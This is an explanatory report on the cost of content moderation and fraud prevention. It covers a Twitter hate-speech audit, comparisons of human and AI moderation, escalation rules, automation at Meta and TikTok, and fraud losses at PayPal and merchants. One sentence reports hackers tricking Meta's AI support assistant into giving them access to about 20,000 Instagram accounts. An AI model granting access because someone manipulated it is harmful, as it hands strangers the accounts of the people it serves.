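The best public evidence on what happens when platforms review too little comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, an audit of Twitter (now X) led by Manuel Tonneau, who also led the study of moderators by language. The researchers sampled 540,000 original tweets in eight languages and in four countries where most users write in English. The sample came from all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, which another team had collected about ten minutes after each was posted. Three native speakers labelled each sampled tweet according to Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct.

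On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. That came to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day across the eight languages, including 11,000 that called for or threatened violence. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one about every two days.

Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The 20% that were gone overstate Twitter's enforcement, because some users delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which only Twitter could impose, explain 8.6 of those 20 percentage points. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted hateful tweets and 8.2% of those who hadn't.

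Enforcement was stronger for other rules. About 56% of scam tweets and 50% of adult tweets had been removed. Nearly all the removed scam tweets came from suspended accounts. Suspension takes little review because one decision removes everything an account has posted. It is harder to use against hate, which often comes from people who mostly post other things.

Twitter doesn't seem to have prioritized the worst cases. Violent tweets disappeared no more often than other hateful ones, and hateful tweets with more early likes, replies and shares were, if anything, less likely to disappear. The evidence on violence is thin because the main sample contained only 60 violent tweets, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 15 points.

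### Why software could rank hate but not judge it

The researchers then tested whether software could have done the job alone. They tried widely used open-source classifiers, Google's Perspective API and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. None caught most of the hate without also flagging many harmless tweets.

Much of this is because hate is rare. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would still be wrong in about four out of five removals. The non-hateful tweets that score highest also resemble hate. Of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores, 38% were offensive, meaning abusive or profane without attacking a protected group. Others quoted hate to condemn it, or depended on context.

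Human judgement is not much of a yardstick here, because the annotators themselves agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral.

Ranking is an easier task for software, because a ranking is useful if hateful tweets tend to score higher than harmless ones, even if no score separates the two groups cleanly. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. A reviewer who reads only that slice finds hate about 16 times as often as one who reads at random. Even so, only about one tweet in 22 there is hateful, so automatically removing the whole slice would take down about 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one. The other half of the hate is spread over the remaining 96.8% of tweets, so each further gain in quality costs more than the last.

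Better ranking reduces the number of reviews needed to reach a given target. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) applies a method lawyers use to find most of the relevant documents in a large collection without reading all of it. Reviewers label a small batch, a model learns from the labels and picks the next batch, and the cycle repeats. Finding 80% of the personal attacks among 115,737 Wikipedia comments took 92,590 reviews when reviewers read comments at random, about 47,000 with a model trained on randomly chosen comments, and about 21,000 with a model trained on the comments for which it made the most uncertain predictions. Savings of that size may not carry over to Twitter, since attacks made up as much as 13% of the Wikipedia comments.

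### The price of a quality target

The Twitter researchers simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people decide which to remove. The software multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of its early engagement, plus one. The logarithm kept a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else. Reviewers read from the top until their hours ran out. The researchers measured success by the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that removal would have prevented, using engagement as a proxy for exposure.

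The main assumptions were:

- Three people review each tweet independently, and each reviewer gets through 100 tweets an hour.
- Each position is staffed for eight hours a day, every day of the year.
- Pay is $20 an hour for English and the equivalent in local purchasing power elsewhere, which comes to about $15 for German and $4.50 for Arabic.
- Reviewers always remove the hate they see, and do so before many people have engaged with it.

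The researchers started with the staffing X reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators worked on hate speech, matching hate speech's share of X's manual decisions in 2024. That workforce would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate speech, averaged over the six languages for which X gave figures.

Preventing 80% across all eight languages would take 21,665 positions and cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. English alone would cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million. Much of the total comes from Arabic and Turkish, where the software is worst at ranking hate.

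The study compared these costs with the largest fines that regulators can impose. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and the DSA up to 6%. Germany's earlier law, the Network Enforcement Act, allowed up to €50 million, or about $52.5 million at the time. English moderation would cost far less than the UK maximum, and German moderation less than half the German maximum. Moderating all eight languages would cost more than the DSA maximum and less than the UK one, though the difference from the UK maximum is not statistically significant. The English and German costs make the fairer comparison, because no single regulator oversees content in all eight languages.

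The researchers concluded that these fines are high enough to make moderation the rational choice, provided regulators enforce them. A company that cared only about fines would need to expect at least a 13% yearly chance of the maximum UK fine before spending 1.3% of revenue to avoid it. Actual penalties have been much smaller. Germany fined Facebook €2 million over its complaint reporting, and the first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules.

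### A floor for the bill

Human review would cost the least if the ranking were perfect, because reviewers would then see only the 225,000 hateful tweets a day. Under the same assumptions about speed and care, reviewing each tweet three times would mean 675,000 reviews, or 6,750 hours at 100 reviews an hour. At $20 an hour, that is $135,000 a day, or about $49 million a year, roughly 1% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Lower wages outside the US would reduce the cost further.

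The real cost is several times higher, mostly because the ranking is imperfect. To find 80% of the hateful tweets, reviewers in the simulation would have to check about 7.1 million tweets a day, of which 180,000, or about 1 in 39, would be hateful.

Even the simulated costs are incomplete, because they cover wages but not managers, training, software or paid leave, which alone would add about 6%. They also exclude the spare reviewers a real platform would need at busy hours, since preventing exposure means reviewing a tweet soon after someone posts it.

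How much the company pays depends heavily on the target it sets for the same users and the same tweets:

| Target | Reviewers per tweet | Positions | Yearly cost | Share of 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find all hateful tweets, with perfect ranking | 3 | 844 | $49 million | 1.0% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | $132 million | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | $401 million | 7.9% |
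| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | $279 million | 5.5% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | $843 million | 16.6% |

Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets costs about half as much as finding 80% of the tweets themselves, because few of them attract much attention. Two-thirds had no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% accounted for 80% of all engagement with hate.

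Yearly review cost is N·a·p·k·w/r, where N and a are still users and posts per user, p is now the share of posts that people review, k is the number of reviewers per post, w is the hourly wage and r is the number of reviews per hour. If only N changes, review cost grows in proportion to users, apart from the small savings from pooling. But the company chooses p and k. Switching from the exposure target to the tweet-count target, with three reviewers per post, raises review cost about as much as doubling the number of users would.

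An elasticity estimated from headcounts is of little use unless moderation quality stayed the same. TikTok's EU moderator count fell while its audience grew, which could reflect better software or a decision to let more content through.

### Objections to the Twitter evidence

The tweets date from just before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and X has changed its rules and staff since then. The sale fell within the five months before the follow-up check, but the researchers think the old team did most of the enforcement they measured, since that team stayed for about a month. Leaving out accounts that the new owners reinstated did not change the results.

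Newer evidence also suggests that a lot of hateful content stays online. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* describes a World Jewish Congress audit of 754 posts that Jewish users in Europe had submitted since February 2025. In May 2026, 81.3% were still online, and posts that users had flagged to the platform were almost as likely to still be online as the rest. Facebook, Instagram and X had each removed between 12% and 15%, while TikTok had removed 64%. Users chose which posts to submit, and only about 73 were from TikTok. The audit also classified posts by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism rather than the platforms' own rules, so some posts may not have broken any platform rule. X also enforced its rules on posts that dehumanised or threatened Muslims inconsistently, according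 to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026).

The cost estimates are more out of date than the finding about removal. They combine tweets from 2022, staffing from 2023 and revenue from 2021. If X now earns less than Twitter did, the same cost would be a larger share of its revenue.

Another objection is that the researchers, as outsiders, could rank tweets using only public classifiers and early engagement. A platform also has each account's history, its users' reports and its own forecasts of how far a post will spread, and it can train software on millions of past decisions. Better ranking would move the cost towards the $49 million floor, and using one reviewer per tweet would cut that floor to about $16 million. The simulation therefore probably overstates the labour needed. However, Twitter had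 such data in 2022 and most of the hate still stayed up, so good tools don't guarantee good enforcement.

The audit also covered only hate speech in text. Software may rank scams or adult material better than hate speech, which would make them cheaper to police. Video is likely to cost more, because Facebook's reviewers could spend anywhere from a few seconds to many minutes on a job. If hate speech takes up 31% of manual decisions, reviewing every kind of harm would need roughly three times as many people as reviewing hate speech alone, assuming each decision takes about as long.

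## What automated moderation saves and where its errors cost money

At the wages in the Twitter simulation, having one person review one English tweet costs 20 cents. A language model can judge a minute of video for about 2 cents. That gap has led the largest platforms to hand most of their review work to software. Their net savings depend on how often the software is wrong and who pays for its mistakes.

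### The price of one decision

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost and accuracy of AI models and professional reviewers on the same videos. The researchers work at Zefr, which tells advertisers which videos are safe to place ads beside. They took 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three subjects that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and content for children. The reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video, and a senior colleague checked a sample of their decisions. Six AI models received the same footage, along with the video's text and either a transcript or the sound, and answered yes-or-no questions about it.

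The study scored everyone by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of risky videos caught) and has a maximum of 1. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the published precision and recall, rounded to the nearest five.

| Reviewer | F1 | Cost of 1,500 videos | Cost per video | Safe videos wrongly flagged | Risky videos missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents | 15 | 25 |
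| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | $56 | 3.8 cents | 155 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | 1.8 cents | 115 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7 cents | 60 | 125 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents | 45 | 145 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents | 105 | 115 |

Google's Gemini models caught about as many risky videos as people did but flagged far more safe ones. OpenAI's GPT models flagged fewer safe videos than Gemini but missed more risky ones. Some mistakes came from single words. Two models mistook a video about a lawn care company, titled "grass dealer", for drug content, and all six made the same mistake with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction.

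In the table, human reviewers made about 115 fewer mistakes than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and cost $946 more, or about $8 for each mistake avoided. Paying people to review every video is worthwhile only if the average mistake costs the company more than that.

These prices date from 2025, and the study used batch requests, which providers usually discount because the answers come back with a delay. The token counts are a better guide to later costs. The Gemini and GPT models read between about 220,000 and 550,000 tokens per video, so a model matches the reviewers' 65 cents at a price between $1.20 and $2.90 per million tokens. The small models in the study cost 3 to 7 cents per million. At a hypothetical $5 per million, a model would cost $1.10 to $2.80 per video, more than a person. But judging by the number of answers, the study used separate requests for about 40 questions about each video,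 and combining them in one request would cut the cost several times over.

The accuracy scores may not carry over to a platform. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. More than half of the sampled videos were risky. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite flagged about 17% of the safe videos, so if only one video in a hundred were risky, about 19 out of 20 of its flags would be wrong. The real share of wrong flags would probably be lower, because safe videos in a sample about drugs or war are likely to be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

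### When to send a case to a person

A company doesn't have to choose between people and models for every case. It can use a cascade, in which a cheap check covers everything and a costlier one covers only what the cheap check passes on. The company should send a case to a person when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review. If the model has a probability e of being wrong, a mistake costs M and a review costs R, then a review pays when

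e × M > R, or e > R/M

If a human review costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $5, a person should review every case in which the model is more than 10% likely to be wrong.

The difficulty is knowing e. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of them Zefr staff, trained a small statistical model to predict it in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They made each language model answer with a single digit for yes, no, too little evidence or unclear rule. The predictor then combined the probabilities the language model assigned to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it answered "too little evidence" or "unclear rule". An "unclear rule" answer is also useful in itself, because the company can rewrite the policy instead of paying for the same doubtful review repeatedly. The study left out step-by-step reasoning because it made the models overconfident.

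Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of a mistake, which they estimated from the customers a company loses through undetected errors. Their totals imply about 54 cents for a review and 85 cents for a mistake. They tested the predictor on about 900 judgements of English texts, 150 of which the language model had got wrong. The results for GPT-4o mini were:

| Policy | Cases sent to people | Mistakes caught | Published cost | Reviews plus remaining mistakes |
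|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best simple confidence rule | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $123 |
| Review everything | about 900 | 150 | not given | about $490 |

The third and fifth columns are calculated from the published figures, and they change the result. The study's cost formula adds the cost of every mistake the system misses and subtracts the cost of every mistake it catches, so each catch counts twice. If we add up only the costs of reviews and remaining mistakes, the predictor's total is $123, which is still much less than the simple rule's $219 but only $4 less than the total for trusting the model every time. For the six other models tested on these texts, the total is between about $128 and $163, so always trusting the model would have been at least as cheap.

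This is because mistakes cost little. At a ratio of 0.64, a review pays only if the model is more likely wrong than right, and few cases are that doubtful. If a mistake cost $5, always trusting GPT-4o mini would cost $750, and using the same predictor would cut that to about $330. Better predictions help most where mistakes are expensive, but the predictor doesn't work for every model. On the 1,500 videos from the earlier study, it saved no money over the simple rule for two of Alibaba's Qwen models or for Llama.

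### How far Meta and TikTok have gone

Meta said in its March announcement that it would deploy the new systems only where they consistently did better than its existing methods. In early tests, the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, according to Meta.

By June, language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The report put the savings at billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the motive. Reviewers' pay alone can't account for savings that large. The 15,000 reviewers Meta described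 in its early DSA reports would cost roughly £0.5 billion to £1 billion a year at Ofcom's hourly rates, and many work in countries with lower wages. The figure probably includes savings on other work, such as checking advertisements.

Meta says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. The 13% is relative, so if reviewers got 9 of every 100 removals wrong, roughly Meta's rate for all its actions, the new systems would get about 8 wrong. The average could also improve while results in smaller languages got worse.

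Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's automated moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that break no rule, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. One employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). These counts are weak evidence about error rates, because the group can count only the cases it hears about and some of the takedowns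 may have been correct.

Meta has also saved work by enforcing less. In January 2025 it said that scanning for every kind of violation had produced too many mistakes, and it focused its automated systems on severe harms such as terrorism and fraud, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The Danish group Digitalt Ansvar found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025, as cited in a Danish government study, Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026). Any fall in Meta's review costs since then therefore reflects both a lower cost per decision and fewer decisions.

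TikTok automated earlier. It removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and software made 93.8% of those removals without human involvement, according to Mobile Marketing Reads. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* puts the worldwide share at 87% of the 175 million videos removed in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was above 97% of 188 million, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). In August 2025, the company had announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

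### How many decisions were wrong

TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU had been "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If that rate held for all 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives a higher accuracy for the first half of 2025, 99.2% of about 27.8 million removals. The two periods aren't comparable because the later count was the first to include comments.

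Other figures suggest that 2.5 million is too low. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, of the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. The same rate in the EU would mean 5.3 million wrong removals in six months.

TikTok also received 15.4 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025 and reversed 46.2% of the decisions, or about 7.1 million, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that analyses the platforms' official reports. Many of these reversals probably concerned decisions other than removals, since TikTok's most common action is to limit how many people see a post. The Danish study counted 293,000 TikTok decisions a month for every million users, which is roughly 300 million across the EU in six months. The reversals are about 2.4% of that total, almost exactly TikTok's stated error rate. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen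 if TikTok counted a decision as wrong only when it later reversed it. The 97.6% accuracy rate would then leave out all the mistakes that nobody contested.

None of these numbers includes harmful posts that the software left up.

### What a mistake costs the company

Appeals are the most visible cost of automated moderation's errors, but automation saves several times what they cost. Reviewing TikTok's 15.4 million complaints at one minute each would take about 257,000 hours and cost £5 million to £10 million at Ofcom's rates. Having people make the 105 million automated removals at the same pace would have cost £35 million to £68 million, not counting the time they would also have spent on harmless posts.

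The cost of appeals alone can't justify having a person check a decision in advance, because handling an appeal costs about as much as the review that would have prevented it, and only some users appeal. A company that considered only that cost would let software make every decision and correct the mistakes that people complained about.

Platforms can also limit complaints by suspending users who repeatedly file plainly unfounded ones, which the DSA allows. They did so about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of those suspensions. It reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users complained about, compared with 39.1% across all the large platforms that reported outcomes.

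Users who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the DSA. The largest platforms faced about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026 and could consider about 12,400 of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It had nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as a year earlier. Where it could examine the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions, including 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up.

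We can infer little about ordinary decisions from those rates, because people who take a dispute this far tend to have strong cases. In 72% of its decisions, the body found for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The DSA makes a platform pay the body's fees when the user wins, but even at a hypothetical €100 a case, all of the roughly 10,200 decisions would have cost the platforms about €1 million. The decisions aren't binding, and users waited an average of 65 days for one.

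Losing a user costs far more. Meta's revenue was about $34 per monthly user in 2023, so wrongly closing an account could cost it that much in a year if the person never returned. A one-minute review costs 45 to 85 cents. By the escalation rule, a person should check any closure with more than about a 1.3% to 2.5% chance of being wrong. The threshold would be somewhat higher if the calculation used profit instead of revenue, or if some users came back with new accounts. Wrongly deleting one comment rarely drives anyone away, so the threshold for comments is much higher. In line with this, Meta plans to keep people involved in appeals over closed accounts while software takes over repetitive reviews.

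The rule uses only the company's own costs. Someone who loses an account may lose photos, contacts or a business, and people lose money to scammers who reach them through posts that stayed up. If the company doesn't pay for these losses, its value for M is too low, and it will send too few cases to human reviewers. Fines and legal duties can raise M, but only as far as regulators enforce them.

Automating support creates a different risk. Hackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Staff then have to investigate each case and return the account to its owner, which is slow work.

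### What happens to the cost curve

Automation changes every term in the cost formula except the number of users:

| Term | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|
| F, fixed cost | Rises, because the company has to build, train and test the systems |
| G, cost of entering a market | Falls, since one model covers many languages, though perhaps with more mistakes in some of them |
| s, screening one item | Rises if a language model replaces a simpler check |
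| f, flag rate | Can move either way, depending on the model's accuracy and the company's target |
| h, examining a flagged item | Falls sharply |
| L, losses and compensation | Rises with mistakes that drive users away or lead to fines |
| a, items per user | Rises if abusers use AI to produce more |

The hypothetical service from the first section paid 40 cents for each human review. Suppose a language model now examines every flagged item for 2 cents and passes one in ten to a person. The average flagged item then costs 6 cents instead of 40, and the variable cost per user falls from 50 cents to 16.

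| Users | Cost with human review | Cost with a language model first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $25 million | $21.6 million |
| 1 billion | $520 million | $180 million |

The small service saves 14% and the large one 65%, so the elasticity between the two sizes falls from 0.66 to 0.46. Automation strengthens economies of scale because it cuts the costs that grow with users and leaves the fixed cost in place. Screening rises from a fifth of the variable cost to more than 60%. The price of computing would then matter more than wages, and the same may be true for AI providers that screen every conversation.

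Cheap AI could erase the saving by making abuse cheaper to produce. In this example, the variable cost per user returns to 50 cents if items per user roughly triple or if the flag rate rises nearly sevenfold.

There is little evidence of a rise on that scale. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, from the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns of a "flood" of convincing fakes in wartime but gives no count. TikTok's worldwide video removals rose by about 7% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its EU removals fell by about 7% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The number of fake accounts that Facebook acted on fluctuated during 2025 without a clear trend. These counts don't separate abuse made with AI from other abuse, and they leave out whatever the platforms missed. If AI mainly makes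 abuse harder to recognise, removals could stay flat while the harm grew.

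## What fraud prevention costs as a service grows

Companies can measure what a mistake costs them better in fraud than in any other part of trust and safety. When someone pays an online shop with a stolen card, the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank reverses it, which is called a chargeback. According to Patrick McKenzie's essay on payments, *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, the card issuer recovers the money from the shop's payment processor, which recovers it from the shop, so the shop nearly always bears the loss.

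The shop can reduce these losses by checking orders before it ships them. Software scores every order for risk, and staff examine the riskiest. The share of all orders that staff examine is the manual review rate. Some of the orders they refuse are genuine, and these refusals are called false declines. A shop that refuses too many good customers loses more in sales than it saves in fraud. It should therefore add checks only while each extra dollar they cost, including lost sales, prevents at least a dollar of losses.

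### How much fraud to accept

Suppose a shop takes 10 million $50 orders a year, and 0.5% of them are fraudulent. Each fraudulent order costs the shop $40 for the goods and $10 for bank fees and handling the dispute, so fraud would cost $2.5 million a year if none were stopped. Staff review 3% of orders at $3 each, which costs $0.9 million. They stop 70% of the fraud, saving $1.75 million, but also refuse 10,000 good orders that would each have earned $10, which costs another $0.1 million. The net gain is $0.75 million.

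Whether 3% is the right review rate depends on how much fraud reviewers caught among the least risky orders in that 3%. Software ranks the orders by risk, so each further batch contains less fraud than the one before. The table extends the example to other review rates, using invented catch rates.

| Orders reviewed | Fraud stopped | Losses prevented | Cost of reviews and false declines | Net gain |
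|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | $1.00 million | $0.33 million | $0.67 million |
| 2% | 56% | $1.40 million | $0.67 million | $0.73 million |
| 3% | 70% | $1.75 million | $1.00 million | $0.75 million |
| 4% | 78% | $1.95 million | $1.33 million | $0.62 million |

Reviewing 4% of orders instead of 3% would cost another $333,000 and prevent only $200,000 of losses, so the shop does best to stop at about 3% and accept the remaining 15,000 fraudulent orders. A review costs $3.33, including its share of false declines, and a fraudulent order costs $50. By the escalation rule for moderation, an order is therefore worth reviewing only if it is more than about 6.7% likely to be fraudulent.

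At that point fraud costs the shop $1.75 million a year, or 0.35% of sales. Losses make up $0.75 million of this, and prevention makes up the other $1 million. Companies rarely publish what they spend on prevention, so a published loss rate can understate the cost of fraud by half or more.

The best level of fraud also depends on profit margins. McKenzie argues that sellers of software, games and streaming tolerate far more fraud than sellers of phones, because a stolen copy costs them almost nothing while a lost customer costs them nearly the full price. If the invented shop sold software that cost $5 a copy to supply, a fraudulent order would cost it $15 and a false decline would cost it $45. Reviewing 3% of orders would then cost $1.35 million and save $0.53 million, and even reviewing 1% would lose money.

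According to Complex Systems' *APIs of evil*, McKenzie credits Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money* with the idea that the best amount of fraud is above zero. *The Persistent Limits of Fraud Prevention in Historical Perspective* finds a similar balance between tolerance and prevention in premodern England.

The invented shop's fraud rate stays at 0.5% whatever the shop does, which is unrealistic because people try fraud more often when they expect to get away with it. Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner (2021), in *Insurance Claims Fraud*, therefore model both the policyholder, who alone knows the true loss, and the insurer, which can pay to audit the claim. If the shop stopped reviewing orders, its fraud rate would probably rise, so the first reviews are worth more than the table shows.

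As with moderation mistakes, the calculation leaves out other people's losses, such as the cardholder's time. A platform that earns money from scammers' ads has even less reason to stop them. McKenzie sees a role for regulation where companies can take risks at other people's expense, as with identity theft.

### PayPal's losses as its payment volume tripled

Payment companies publish loss rates, which can be used to test whether fraud costs less per dollar processed as a company grows. PayPal reports its transaction losses, which cover fraud, chargebacks and refunds under its protection programmes for buyers and sellers. The figures come from the annual report in PayPal's *2021 Proxy Statement* (2021) and its *2Q 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026).

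| Period | Payment volume | Transaction losses | Losses per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $578 billion | $1,059 million | 18 cents |
| 2019 | $712 billion | $1,092 million | 15 cents |
| 2020 | $936 billion | $1,135 million | 12 cents |
| First half of 2025 | $861 billion | $661 million | 8 cents |
| First half of 2026 | $950 billion | $599 million | 6 cents |

PayPal's losses have barely changed in dollars while its volume has more than tripled. The elasticity of losses with respect to volume was 0.14 from 2018 to 2020, and 0.10 over the whole period if the 2026 half-year figures are doubled to estimate the full year. Active accounts grew more slowly than volume, from 267 million to 439 million, so the elasticity with respect to accounts is higher, about 0.25, but still far below 1.

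Size alone can't explain the fall in PayPal's losses. At an elasticity of 0.10, the 10% growth in volume between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 should have raised losses by about 1%, but they fell by 9%. PayPal attributes the fall to less fraud, its efforts to reduce risk and higher recoveries. More of its volume also now comes from Braintree, which processes card payments for other companies. Merchants normally bear the chargebacks on these payments, so growth at Braintree can lower PayPal's loss rate even if fraud doesn't fall.

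The series also leaves out the cost of prevention, which PayPal doesn't report separately. PayPal probably counts fraud staff and engineers under customer support and operations or under technology and development. These two categories together cost 56 cents per $100 of volume in 2018 and 27 cents in the first half of 2026. Most of that money has nothing to do with fraud, and spending on fraud work could have grown faster than the rest. Still, the trend gives no sign that PayPal achieved its lower losses by spending more per dollar handled.

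The decline is slower across the whole card industry. Fraud losses worldwide fell 1.2% to $33.41 billion in 2024, on $51.92 trillion of card payments and withdrawals, according to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). That is 6.4 cents per $100, down from 6.6 cents in 2023. In *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*, the trade publication expected a further fall for 2025. In Australia, card fraud fell from 7.8 to 7.2 cents per $100 in the 2025 financial year while spending grew, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. FICO, which sells fraud detection, reports record European losses of €1,692 million in *Card Fraud Losses Hit New High*, but it does not compare the total with spending, so the figure does not show whether the rate rose.

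A larger market doesn't necessarily lose less to fraud per dollar spent. The United States bore nearly 42% of global card fraud losses in 2024, according to the Nilson Report. Those losses equal roughly 12 cents per $100 of the $11.24 trillion spent on American cards in 2023, more than twice the rate in the rest of the world.

### What merchants report

Sellers' own accounts are less precise. The Merchant Risk Council, a trade association for people who manage payments and fraud, surveyed 1,278 merchants in 37 countries in late 2025. Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, which sell payment and dispute services, sponsored the survey. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) gives these averages:

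| Merchants | Yearly online revenue | Revenue lost to payment fraud | Orders reviewed by staff | Orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $50,000 to $5 million | 3.4% | 21% | 5.1% |
| Mid-size | $5 million to $50 million | 4.5% | 24% | 6.0% |
| Large | over $50 million | 3.2% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Council members | mostly over $50 million | 0.6% | 8% | 2.8% |

The loss rates look far too high. The average for all merchants, 3.5% of revenue, is more than fifty times the Nilson Report's rate for cards. Online payments are riskier than payments in shops, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The rates are respondents' estimates, and the average counts a shop with $100,000 of sales as much as one with $100 million.

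The review rates are more useful because respondents are more likely to know them. Small and large merchants review nearly the same share of orders, so a shop with a thousand times as many orders would need about 950 times as many reviews, an elasticity of 0.99. On this evidence, review labour grows almost in proportion to orders. Automation reduces that labour for merchants of every size, and the average review rate has fallen from 25% in 2024 to 21%.

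The survey doesn't report what share of revenue merchants spend on fraud prevention. If a review cost $3 and an order were worth $50, as in the invented shop, reviewing 21% of orders would cost 1.3% of sales. The share of fraud professionals who name lower costs as their top priority rose from 10% in 2024 to 29%. But 56% of senior staff expect to spend more on tools over the next two years, and 48% expect to spend more on people.

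Merchants put the average cost of resolving one case of first-party misuse, in which a customer disputes a purchase they really made, at $82. Stripe, a payments company, gives a lower figure of $35 for every $100 in dispute, according to Plushcap (2026), which summarises company blogs. If the invented shop paid $82 per dispute instead of $10, a fraudulent order would cost it $122, and any order with more than a 2.7% chance of being fraudulent would be worth reviewing. Raising the review rate from 3% to 4% would still cost $333,000 but would prevent about $488,000 of losses.

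### Richer targets and faster learners

Criminals have fixed costs too. Suppose a gang must spend $50,000 to find a way past a shop's checks, and the method earns $20 on one order in 10,000 before the shop closes the gap. At 10 million orders a year the gang could earn only $20,000, so it would stay away. At 100 million it could earn $200,000. A growing service therefore attracts attacks that weren't worthwhile when it was small, and its fraud rate can rise even if its checks are as good as before.

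Criminals can also reuse methods and buy them from specialists. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* from Recorded Future, a security company, describes industrial-scale support services for purchase scams and card testing (making small payments to find out which stolen cards still work). Ready-made services make attacks cheaper, so smaller shops become worth attacking too.

New features create new routes for fraud. Large merchants accept an average of 5.0 payment methods, and small ones accept 4.2. Real-time payments, which move money between bank accounts within seconds, are now among the five most widely accepted methods, and 38% of merchants reported fraud through them in the past year. The most common type of fraud overall, reported by 41%, was abuse of refunds and other shop policies, which doesn't require a stolen card. Each route requires its own rules and data. Merchants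 also expect payments by AI agents to become another route.

However, a large service sees more attacks and so can learn from them faster. The council's members are mostly large companies, and they reported 5.2 kinds of attack in the past year, against 3.8 for other large merchants. Yet members lost 0.6% of revenue to fraud, compared with 3.9% for the others, and refused fewer orders. Only 63 members answered the questions on fraud, and many of them are fraud specialists, so some of the difference must come from expertise. The council thinks members may report more attacks partly because they detect more. The comparison is also between large companies, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of better staff and data.

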